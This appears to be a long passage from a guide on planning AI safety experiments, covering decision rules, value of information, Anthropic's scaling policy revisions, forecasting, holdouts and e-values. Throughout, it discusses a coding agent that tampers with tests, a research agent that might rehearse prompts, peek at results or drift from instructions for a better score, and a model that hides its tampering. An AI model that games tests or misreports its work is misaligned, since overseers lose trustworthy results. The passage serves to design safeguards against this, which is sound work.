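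*Predicted result, with a probability.* Researchers can use the OSF form to predict the direction of an effect and, optionally, its size. Adding a probability shows how sure they are. Suppose the engineer gives a 60% chance that tampering will fall by at least 5 points, and a sceptical colleague gives 15%. They disagree, so the result will surprise at least one of them. If everybody had said 97%, the team should have asked whether the experiment was worth running. Over many experiments, the team can also check whether claims the engineer rates at 60% come true about 60% of the time.

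The predictions belong in a file that the research agent can't open, so that it can't copy them if its experiment fails.

### Keeping a record of everything else

*Pilot history.* The first question in *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* is whether the researcher has already collected any data, and the form marks "yes" as a discouraged answer. That works for a survey of students, but a research agent could run a hundred trial versions in a morning, and some of them would be useful, so it is more practical to ask what it tried. Vaccaro asks how many prompts and models the researcher tested, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt is one of fifteen.

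Carro and colleagues place pilots after registration and let evaluators adjust the protocol if they record the changes. For a research agent, it makes more sense to finish and list the pilots first, then register a plan that is ready to run. If the design has to depend on a pilot, Vaccaro lets researchers register a rule for adapting the design. One of her examples is adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

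*Log of deviations.* Something will go wrong in 2,000 runs. For example, a provider may withdraw a model, or 40 supposedly impossible tasks may turn out to be possible. The log should record each change to the plan and, most importantly, whether the research agent had already seen any results when it made the change. Dropping 40 faulty tasks before anyone knows the tampering rates is routine. Dropping them afterwards may also be routine, but the report should then give the result with and without those tasks. Otterson published a log of deviations along with his data and code.

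*A separate place for exploration.* While reading the runs, the research agent may notice that the retrained version tampers only when the instructions mention a deadline. This could be its most valuable finding, but the agent should record it in a separate section, as a suggestion for another experiment, and not change the verdict. In Wei and colleagues' strict version of this rule, the agent may propose revised analyses when a claim fails, but it can't change the question, the predicted direction or the pass marks. Each attempt makes the correction for multiple tests stricter, and any success counts as exploratory until it holds up on data that the agent has not used.

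### The vague task and the finished one

The engineer's request contained only the claim. The middle column shows how a research agent might fill in the rest without further instructions.

| Field | Vague version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and rival explanations | The new training makes the agent more honest. | The training lowers the share of impossible tasks in which the agent tampers with the tests. Rivals: it is worse at editing files (also run 1,000 ordinary tasks); it hides its tampering (a person reads 100 runs that passed as clean). |
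| Baseline and its source | The old version | The agent that customers use now, with its current instructions, run again in this study. It tampered in 20% of 500 runs last month. |
| Primary outcome | Tampering | The share of runs in which a script finds a change to the test files or their settings |
| Models and prompts | The latest ones | Exact versions, the full text of each prompt, and the same output limit for both, with a count of runs that reach it |
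| Sample size | Enough to be sure | The same 1,000 impossible tasks for both versions, one run each |
| Exclusions | Failed runs | None. Repeat any run that crashes before the coding agent acts. Time-outs, refusals and cut-off replies count. |
| Stopping rule | When the result is clear | Each run ends after an hour. The study ends after 2,000 runs on impossible tasks, and nobody sees the rates before then. |
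| Analysis | Compare the two versions | The difference between the two rates with a 95% interval, from a script already tested on made-up data |
| Prediction | It should work. | Chance of a fall of at least 5 points: engineer 60%, colleague 15%. The research agent can't see this. |
| Decision rule | Adopt it if it works. | Adopt, abandon or inconclusive, as defined above. Don't adopt if either rival explanation holds up. |
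| Pilot history | Not mentioned | Three wordings of the task, 20 runs each on the old version. The team kept the clearest. |
| Deviations | Not mentioned | A dated log that says whether the research agent had seen any results |
| Exploration | Mixed in with the results | A separate section that can suggest new experiments but can't change the verdict |

The finished version is much longer than the vague one, but the research agent would otherwise have had to settle most of these points while looking at the results. The agent can draft most of the entries itself. The developer has to supply the 5-point threshold and the three actions, because they depend on what the training costs and how much harm the tampering does.

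## When would an experiment's result change a decision?

An experiment can change a decision only if at least one possible result would lead somebody to act differently from how they would have acted without it. The value of information, which the previous section introduced, puts a number on this:

value = Σ P(r) × [best expected payoff given r] − [best expected payoff without the experiment]

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, and the sum is over all possible results. The "best" payoff is the payoff of the action that looks best at that point. Before subtracting the experiment's costs, the value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the result.

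### One release decision and two tests

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release an AI system. Releasing a sound system is worth +10 (in millions of dollars, say), releasing an unsafe one is worth −40, and holding back is worth 0. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is unsafe. The expected payoff from releasing it is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5,

so without a test the developer should hold back.

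Two tests are available. The thorough test fails 90% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones. The quick test fails 30% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The payoffs in this table are already weighted by the probability of each result.

| Test and result | Chance that the system is sound and gets this result | Chance that it is unsafe and gets this result | Payoff from releasing | Best action |
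|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough: pass | 56% | 3% | +4.4 | Release |
| Thorough: fail | 14% | 27% | −9.4 | Hold back |
| Quick: pass | 63% | 21% | −2.1 | Hold back |
| Quick: fail | 7% | 9% | −2.9 | Hold back |

With the thorough test, the developer releases the system after a pass and holds it back after a fail, for an average payoff of 4.4 instead of 0. The test is worth running if it costs less than 4.4. A perfect test would be worth 7, since the developer would release the system if and only if it was safe.

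The quick test has no value for this decision, even though it fails unsafe systems three times as often as safe ones. A pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 30% to 25%, and a fail raises it to 56%. A researcher could write an accurate paper about that difference, but the developer will hold back whatever the result.

How good does a test have to be? Releasing pays only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 20%, which means odds of more than 4 to 1 that it is sound. The developer starts with odds of 7 to 3. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sound system passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. The ratio therefore has to exceed

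4 ÷ (7/3) = 12/7 ≈ 1.7.

For the thorough test it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. For the quick test it is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

This also gives a minimum size for an experiment. Suppose an unsafe system does something dangerous in 2% of conversations, like the model in the first section, and a safe system never does. An agent that holds 20 conversations with an unsafe system will see nothing dangerous 67% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.67, or 1.5, which is too low to justify a release. The agent needs at least 27 conversations before any result could change the decision, and at 27 the test is still worth less than 0.1. With 100 conversations it is worth 5.4, and with 200 it is worth 6.8. Going from 200 to 400 adds only 0.2. The team in the previous section could use the same method to decide whether its extra 1,600 runs were worth doing.

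A test's value also depends on how likely the developer already thought it was that the system is unsafe. The quick test can change the developer's decision only if that probability is between about 8% and 24%, and the thorough test only if it is between about 5% and 67%. Both tests are most valuable at 20%, where the developer has no preference between releasing the system and holding it back.

Higher stakes can make a good test useless, because even a pass may no longer change the decision. If releasing an unsafe system meant a loss of 400 rather than 40, a pass would need a likelihood ratio of about 17 to justify release, and the developer would hold back even after a pass on the thorough test. A test good enough to justify releasing a customer-service chatbot may therefore be useless for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

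A weakness of this method is that somebody has to supply the 30%, the +10 and the −40, and a motivated person can pick numbers that favour the experiment they already want to run. The ranges help. Two colleagues who put the risk at 10% and 50% can agree that the thorough test is worth running without settling who is right. They will disagree about the quick test, but they will find that out before anyone runs it.

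### Ruling out hypotheses and stopping trials

Scientists had a version of this idea that dealt with hypotheses rather than payoffs. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt credited the faster progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics to a routine that their researchers followed more regularly than other scientists did. They wrote down several rival hypotheses, devised an experiment in which each outcome would rule out at least one, ran it cleanly, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained.

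One of his examples is the question of whether the bonds in benzene's ring alternate between two types or are all equivalent. Replacing two of the hydrogen atoms should produce five different compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are equivalent. There are three, but either number would have eliminated a hypothesis.

Platt suggested that scientists ask of any experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" He also adopted the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's warning that a researcher with a single hypothesis grows attached to it and starts forcing the facts to fit. Listing several hypotheses makes it easier to give one up, which is another reason to include rival explanations in a plan.

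Platt's article has had many followers, but *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that it has also been severely criticised for idealising Platt's favourite fields and for its history and philosophy. A more practical limitation of Platt's approach is that safety experiments usually measure rates, which rarely rule anything out. After a pass on the thorough test, there is still a 5% chance that the system is unsafe, so Platt would want a cleaner experiment, even though the developer has learned enough to act.

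The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing handles imperfect results better. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. The thorough test is a fairly severe test of the claim that the system is safe, because 90% of unsafe systems would fail it, but the quick test is not, because 70% of them would pass.

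Severity depends on how hard a test probes a claim, regardless of what anyone stands to gain or lose, so a severe test can still be useless for a decision. If the developer had thought there was only a 2% chance that the system was unsafe, failing the thorough test would raise that to about 8%. That is still below 20%, so the developer would release the system anyway.

In many large drug trials, a committee looks at the data at planned points, and the protocol states which results should stop the trial because the drug works, does harm, or has little chance of showing a benefit. Statisticians have to allow for the repeated looks, because testing five times at p < 0.05 gives a false positive rate of about 14%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock calculated that a threshold of about 0.016 at each of five equally spaced looks keeps the overall rate at 5%.

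A research agent could follow a similar rule. The first section's warning against checking results and stopping when they look good doesn't apply if the plan fixes the number of checks and a stricter threshold in advance. Stopping early can save a lot of money when an effect is much larger than expected. It is probably safest for a script to check the results and tell the agent only whether to stop or continue.

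### Rules that developers set for themselves

AI developers have tried to set decision rules for much larger choices. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stronger safeguards if a model crossed a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and to pause if it couldn't. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks are like a plan for one very long experiment, in which the developer names the action before it has the test results.

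The results were hard to interpret. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said the thresholds had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. If dangerous and harmless models both pass, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

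Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. An experiment's decision rule needs a similar default for inconclusive results, set in advance, or the people involved will argue about the default once they know which side it favours.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version replaced prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to show that a model was well short of the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons not to choose a test years before using it, but they apply much less to an experiment that an agent will finish next week.

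In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low by itself. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

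The old commitment always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

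Anthropic's rule change partly resembles a medical researcher switching outcomes after seeing the data. Anthropic changed the rule after evaluations had produced uncomfortable results, though before reaching the highest thresholds. It also announced the change, gave its reasons and kept a log, which is more than researchers did in most of the trials in Goldacre's sample. Disclosure helps readers of a drug trial, who need to know which analysis the researchers planned, but it doesn't ensure that a pause commitment holds when keeping it becomes difficult, as this one was supposed to.

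Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Still, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

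A decision rule is less useful than it seems if the person bound by it won't follow it. If a company will release its model whatever an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no value for the release decision, even if a published policy links the two. It might still affect which safeguards the company adds or what it tells the public. Anyone relying on a decision rule should therefore ask whether the person bound by it would follow it, preferably at a time when following it would require little sacrifice.

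Some flaws in a rule appear only when someone applies it to a particular case. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that AI tools dramatically speeding up research would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed flat because other sources of progress were slowing. A team running a small experiment can look for such cases in advance by making up a few awkward results and checking what they would have to do under the rule.

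### Writing down what people expect

The 30% in the release example was a forecast, and the value of the test depended on it. So people who make forecasts need a reason to be honest. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts in which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 60% chance that a safeguard will work. If she reports 60%, her expected penalty is

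0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If she exaggerates and reports 90%, her expected penalty rises to 0.33. In general, someone who believes p and reports q has an expected penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

The simpler rule, which uses the gap without squaring it, is improper. Her average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

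*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) argues that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of their results. Forecasts show whether a result is surprising, which people find hard to judge afterwards. They also make negative results more interesting, because if experts expected a treatment to work and it does nothing, the study has refuted a common belief and a journal has more reason to publish it.

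Forecasts can also help researchers choose what to test. DellaVigna and colleagues imagine a team that is helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas but enough applicants to test only three. Because it has tracked forecasters' accuracy for years, it knows whose forecasts to weight most heavily. It can drop the ideas that look unlikely to work, or choose those with the highest value of information. These methods can lead to different choices, since the first would keep an idea that everyone is sure will work, even though it may not be worth testing.

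Some evidence suggests that the hypothetical police team's task would be hard. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was good and beat 96% of individual forecasts. But experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience did no better than the rest. Experts as a group were also no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments, which the police team would need to do. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found what its title states. A safety team should therefore average several forecasts rather than simply defer to whoever is most senior.

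Collecting forecasts needn't take long. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms* describes a website where researchers post surveys that take forecasters 5 to 15 minutes. Researchers can read the answers before running the study and make sure to measure anything the forecasters are very unsure about.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal for GovAI, Alan Chan suggests using forecasts to check whether a developer understands its own model. He imagines a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. The developer submits its model with some test results. The regulator then writes new tests of the same general kind and describes them in detail. The developer must predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one, without running them.

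A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't know how its model will behave with real users. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve. The forecast's accuracy could therefore change the regulator's decision, though Chan leaves open which response would be appropriate and when.

Chan also doubts whether the exercise would be worthwhile. A developer that is unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. And if everyone is bad at predicting models, a low score won't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one. He suggests comparing the developer's score with that of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

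He also identifies a problem with incentives. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, which means the scoring rule would no longer be proper. A simple fix is to keep the scoring symmetrical and account for the greater harm when making the decision, as the release example does by counting an unsafe release as four times as bad as a sound release is good.

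Language models can also forecast the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, and tested whether models could predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training were right on about half.

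Five human experts also judged each of 45 pairs, all about language processing. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained model. The sample is small, and choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact would have got 27 right.

The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, so the model couldn't have seen the answers. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 63.6% of 33 cases. A rough 95% interval runs from 47% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, so even modestly accurate forecasts could save a lot of work if that accuracy held up. But *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trained smaller models for a similar task, acknowledges that it hasn't shown how much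 such forecasts help when researchers use them to choose ideas.

A model's forecast is a test that takes little effort to run and has its own likelihood ratio. If the model picks the better of two ideas 77% of the time, that ratio is about 3.3, which is enough to decide which idea to try first. It might also be enough to justify a release by the standards of the release example. But the model predicts from patterns in past papers, so it is likely to be least reliable for safety failures nobody has seen before.

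### A trial in which the forecasters were wrong

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's trial of AI coding tools, a well-known recent case of a result that contradicted nearly everyone's expectations. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large, well-established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task, and the programmers recorded their time.

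| Source | Change in time when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

AI made the programmers slower, but they still believed it had made them faster. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI, which the trial was designed to measure.

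METR based the outside experts' pay on their squared error, with a minimum payment of zero. METR acknowledges in a footnote that this floor makes the scoring rule improper, because once the payment reaches zero, a worse forecast doesn't reduce it further. The floor is unlikely to explain why two groups of experts got the direction wrong.

The trial shows a weakness in calculating the value of information. The calculation uses people's own probabilities, so if they are overconfident, it will undervalue the experiments most likely to correct them. The previous section suggested that if everybody is 97% sure of a result, the team should ask whether the experiment is worth running. By that standard, many people in early 2025 would have skipped this trial. In the release example, the thorough test is worth nothing to a developer who thinks the system has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If 20% of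 systems that seem that safe are actually unsafe, the test is worth 5.6.

A team's best protection against overconfidence is a record of its past forecasts. If it was wrong in one in five of the cases where it felt 97% sure, it should use 80% in its calculations. Until it has such a record, it could reserve part of its budget for testing beliefs that everyone shares and that many decisions depend on.

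METR's later work shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both intervals included no effect (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the programmers' expectations affected which people and tasks were in the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers found it hard to record their time because they did other work while an AI agent ran. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than measured,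 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It plans to change the study's design.

METR's other evidence is less direct. In its May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how much people had overestimated the effect before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a model to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, though he notes that colleagues disagree. The forecasters were wrong about early 2025, but they may well be right about the tools of 2026. A manager who banned AI tools in 2025 because of the trial and never reconsidered could now be making a serious mistake. When a result concerns a fast-changing technology, the decision rule should include a date for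 repeating the experiment.

### Research that serves no decision yet

Much good research doesn't inform any decision that the researchers could name. When the physicists Yang and Lee asked whether certain particle reactions treat left and right alike, no product release depended on the answer. Platt describes how one team thought of an experiment over supper, had rearranged the apparatus by midnight, and saw by four in the morning that the reactions treat left and right differently. A format that required researchers to name a decision would have suited this work poorly.

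One reply is that choosing the next experiment is also a decision. In Platt's routine, each result determines which branch the researcher explores next. The value of a result that informs this choice can even be measured in days saved. Suppose a chatbot gives in when users keep asking, and a team thinks it either loses track of its instructions in long conversations or learned in training to please people who insist. The two explanations are equally likely, as far as the team knows, and exactly one is right. Testing each takes a separate ten-day study, so a team that picks a study at random will waste five days on average. If the team first runs a one-day experiment that identifies the right explanation 90% of the time, it will lose only two days on average (one for the experiment, plus a 10% chance of wasting ten), which saves three days.

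The same reasoning applies to the agents in the NeurIPS experiment, which abandoned promising ideas after small tests. Those tests could hardly have helped them decide what to do next. The test described earlier, with 50 conversations for each version of a chatbot, finds no significant difference 86% of the time if the extra training works and 95% of the time if it does nothing. An agent that starts out 50% confident in the training should still be about 48% confident after a nonsignificant result, so it has almost no reason to drop the idea if it was willing to try it before.

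But if "which experiment next" always counts as a decision, no experiment can fail the requirement, because every result influences what a researcher does next in some way. An agent could write "the results will guide future work" every time. The agent therefore has to name at least two possible next steps in its plan and state which results would lead to each. If it would run the same follow-up regardless of the result, it should skip the first experiment and run the follow-up instead.

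Even under this standard, a team could run ten experiments, each determining the next, without learning anything that matters outside the series. Whoever funds the work should therefore occasionally ask what the series is meant to lead to. In applied safety research, it should lead within a few steps to a practical outcome, such as a change to a safeguard or a decision about a release.

In basic research, there may be no decision that an experiment's result would change, and that isn't always a fault. The formula counts only the actions that somebody has already thought of, and the most valuable discoveries often lead to new ones. Inventing a decision for such an experiment would make the plan less honest without making the research more useful. It would be better to label the experiment as basic research, limit its budget, and ask Platt's question about which hypothesis it could disprove.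 The person who assigns the task should apply that label, since an agent that could choose it for itself could easily avoid naming a decision.

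## How can an agent be held to its plan?

As discussed in the section on machine learning, a timestamp proves little if a research agent can run the experiment beforehand and register only what worked. In the tampering experiment, the agent could try eight wordings of the task, register the one that makes the new training look best, and then run it again.

Running the experiment again protects against luck only if the data are new. If the agent reuses the same tasks and sets the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its answers) to zero, the morning's results will mostly repeat the evening's. New tasks would remove the luck, but the agent would still be using the wording that made the training look most effective.

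Preventing such rehearsals means withholding the model the agent will have to use, withholding part of the data, removing the reward for peeking, or not relying on the agent to check its own report.

### A model that doesn't exist yet

Nobody can rehearse on a model that no company has released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, turn this into a protocol with four steps:

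1. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, trying as many versions as they like.
2. They register the plan, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for a company to release an eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on the first one that appears.

They are concerned about research that uses language models to measure things. For example, a researcher who wants to show that a diet programme works could have a model read people's food diaries and judge on which day they ate less. If the first prompt doesn't show an effect, the researcher can keep rewording it until it does.

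Thomas and colleagues provide a template that fits AsPredicted's eight questions. As with Vaccaro's template, researchers provide the full prompts and settings, but they also state a rule for choosing the model. A stranger must be able to tell from the rule whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming families of models, setting checkable limits (such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score), and deciding in advance what to do if a company launches a new family. Researchers also set a limit on unusable answers. If a model exceeds it, they discard that model and move to the next one. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not small or specialised versions, and discarded a model if more than half its answers were unusable.

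They tested the protocol on two questions with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations. The configurations differed in wording, prompt examples, randomness settings, and whether the model judged items singly or in batches of ten. One had the model consider the evidence for the desired answer before replying. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

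| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Label 100 reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI | Say which of two days had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days |
| True answer | 0% AI, since the reviews predate public chatbots | The second day in about 50% of pairs |
| What counted as a false result | At least 3% "AI" | At least 53% "second day" |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
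| Blocked, because they didn't recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |

Most of this work looked back at existing models, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had given false results on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

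The protocol still worked fairly well when a researcher chose strategically. If they registered the configuration with the largest false effect, or the one that had worked most often in the past, the next model still blocked at least 60% of false results. It blocked at least 50% when the researcher used only one company's models, though some of those samples were very small. When Thomas and colleagues adjusted the diary data so that the second day really was lower, the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model.

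In the diary task, a configuration that had given a false result gave another on the next model 27% of the time. But according to the published figures, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration gave a false result (44 of 184), so a configuration that the researcher had picked because it gave the desired result did little better on the next model than one picked at random. Registration is supposed to have this effect, but the small difference also suggests that many of the "hacks" were noise to begin with. A fair coin tossed 100 times will land heads at least 53 times in 31% of trials. A conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 false results reached that. The peer-review task is a better test, because a false result recurred 26% of the time against a base rate of 12%, so some of those prompts had a bias that carried over to the next model.

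Waiting for a new model isn't enough without the commitment. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited and then searched the configurations would probably have found one. The wait is short, since someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited 14.5 days on average.

Many safety questions concern one particular model, and the protocol seems poorly suited to these. A developer that wants to know whether its own coding agent tampers with tests learns little from testing another company's next release. But Thomas and colleagues studied models as instruments, and safety experiments often use a model that way, to judge the results. In the chatbot case, the developer could keep the chatbot fixed, register the judge's instructions, and use the next eligible model as the judge. The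 research agent then couldn't tune those instructions until compliance appeared to fall, though it could still tune the harmful requests.

To prevent that, the developer can test on something else that doesn't exist when the agent files its plan. A colleague can write new requests afterwards, or a script can select tasks using a random number that nobody knows until the next day. The developer could also repeat the training from a different random starting point to check whether the improvement comes from the method or from one lucky run. These substitutes apply the same principle and don't depend on another company's release schedule, though Thomas and colleagues didn't test any of them.

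An agent could still file ten plans and report the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes plans public. A developer with an internal registry can count how many plans the agent filed.

### Locked data and a complete log

An older precaution is the holdout, data that researchers set aside until the final test. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a holdout with a complete record of the agent's search.

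Shin gives the agent written instructions, one script it may edit, a scoring program it may not edit, and a log. The agent changes the script, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. Every attempt stays in the log, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned. Since the agent may edit only one file, software can detect a change to any other and treat that attempt as failed. After the search, the researcher scores the winning script once on the holdout.

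Shin tried this on combining 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area, where the simple average is surprisingly hard to beat. Claude Code ran three separate searches using data up to 2016, and he added the 2017–2025 data only after the searches had ended.

| Search | Attempts | Forecast error compared with the simple average, search data | The same comparison, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
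| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three looked successful on the search data, where search 3 scored better than search 1. On the holdout, search 3 did worse than the simple average, and the other two lost more than half of their advantage over it. Neither of those two beat the average by a statistically significant margin, and the holdout contains only 36 quarters.

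According to the log, the agent also drifted from its instructions. Shin had told it to improve one particular method and not to combine that method with others, but he had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Search 2 ended up with its own ranking-based method, which did best. The instructions were partly to blame because they conflicted. Still, Shin makes a good general point that written instructions don't bind an agent as code does, and that an agent may break them to get a better score. In the tampering experiment, the team should therefore put the output limit, the exclusion rule and the number of runs in a program that the research agent can't edit.

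Shin warns that the holdout may not have been completely clean, because the language model could have learned about the economy of 2017–2025 from its training data even though the files weren't in its workspace. Safety researchers can reduce this risk by writing new test tasks. The log is also useful to an auditor, since the model that looked for faults in Luo's study did no better than chance without a log.

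Researchers can find a single-use holdout frustrating and be tempted to reuse it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen as if by coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500. This method scored over 63% on the holdout, although no method can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time. Using the holdout only to check individual attributes was enough to make its score unreliable.

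Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a result, and the program compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the program confirms only that. If they differ by too much, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such failures. Because each answer reveals so little, the analyst can ask very many questions before the holdout becomes unreliable. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal, identifies the budget as the weakness, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

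A more immediate problem for safety experiments is precision. In the simulation, the program treated scores within about 4 percentage points as close enough, even with 10,000 holdout examples. An agent looking for a 5-point fall in tampering across 1,000 tasks needs more precision than that. When new test cases are easy to produce, making a fresh holdout is simpler.

But the principle of telling the agent as little as possible is useful anyway, and Dwork and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the benefit. If an agent has received k yes-or-no answers about the holdout, it can have seen at most 2^k different sequences of answers. Its choice of the next test can therefore raise that test's false-positive rate by a factor of 2^k at most. For a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, five answers could raise the rate to no more than

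2⁵ × 0.1% = 3.2%.

An agent that sees an exact score after every attempt learns much more than five yes-or-no answers, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless.

### Statistics that allow peeking

The stricter thresholds in the previous section let researchers look at their data a fixed number of times. With e-values, researchers can look as often as they like and don't need to decide in advance when to stop.

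An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (usually, that there is no effect) is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reforms, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. So a researcher who will accept an error rate of α can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for the usual 5%.

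In the tampering experiment, the engineer claims that the new training has cut the coding agent's rate of tampering from 20% to 10%. After each run, the team asks how much more likely that outcome would be at a rate of 10% than at 20%. If the agent tampered, the answer is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If it didn't, the answer is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. The e-value is the product of these numbers so far. The bet is fair if nothing has changed, because on average each run then multiplies the e-value by

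0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1.

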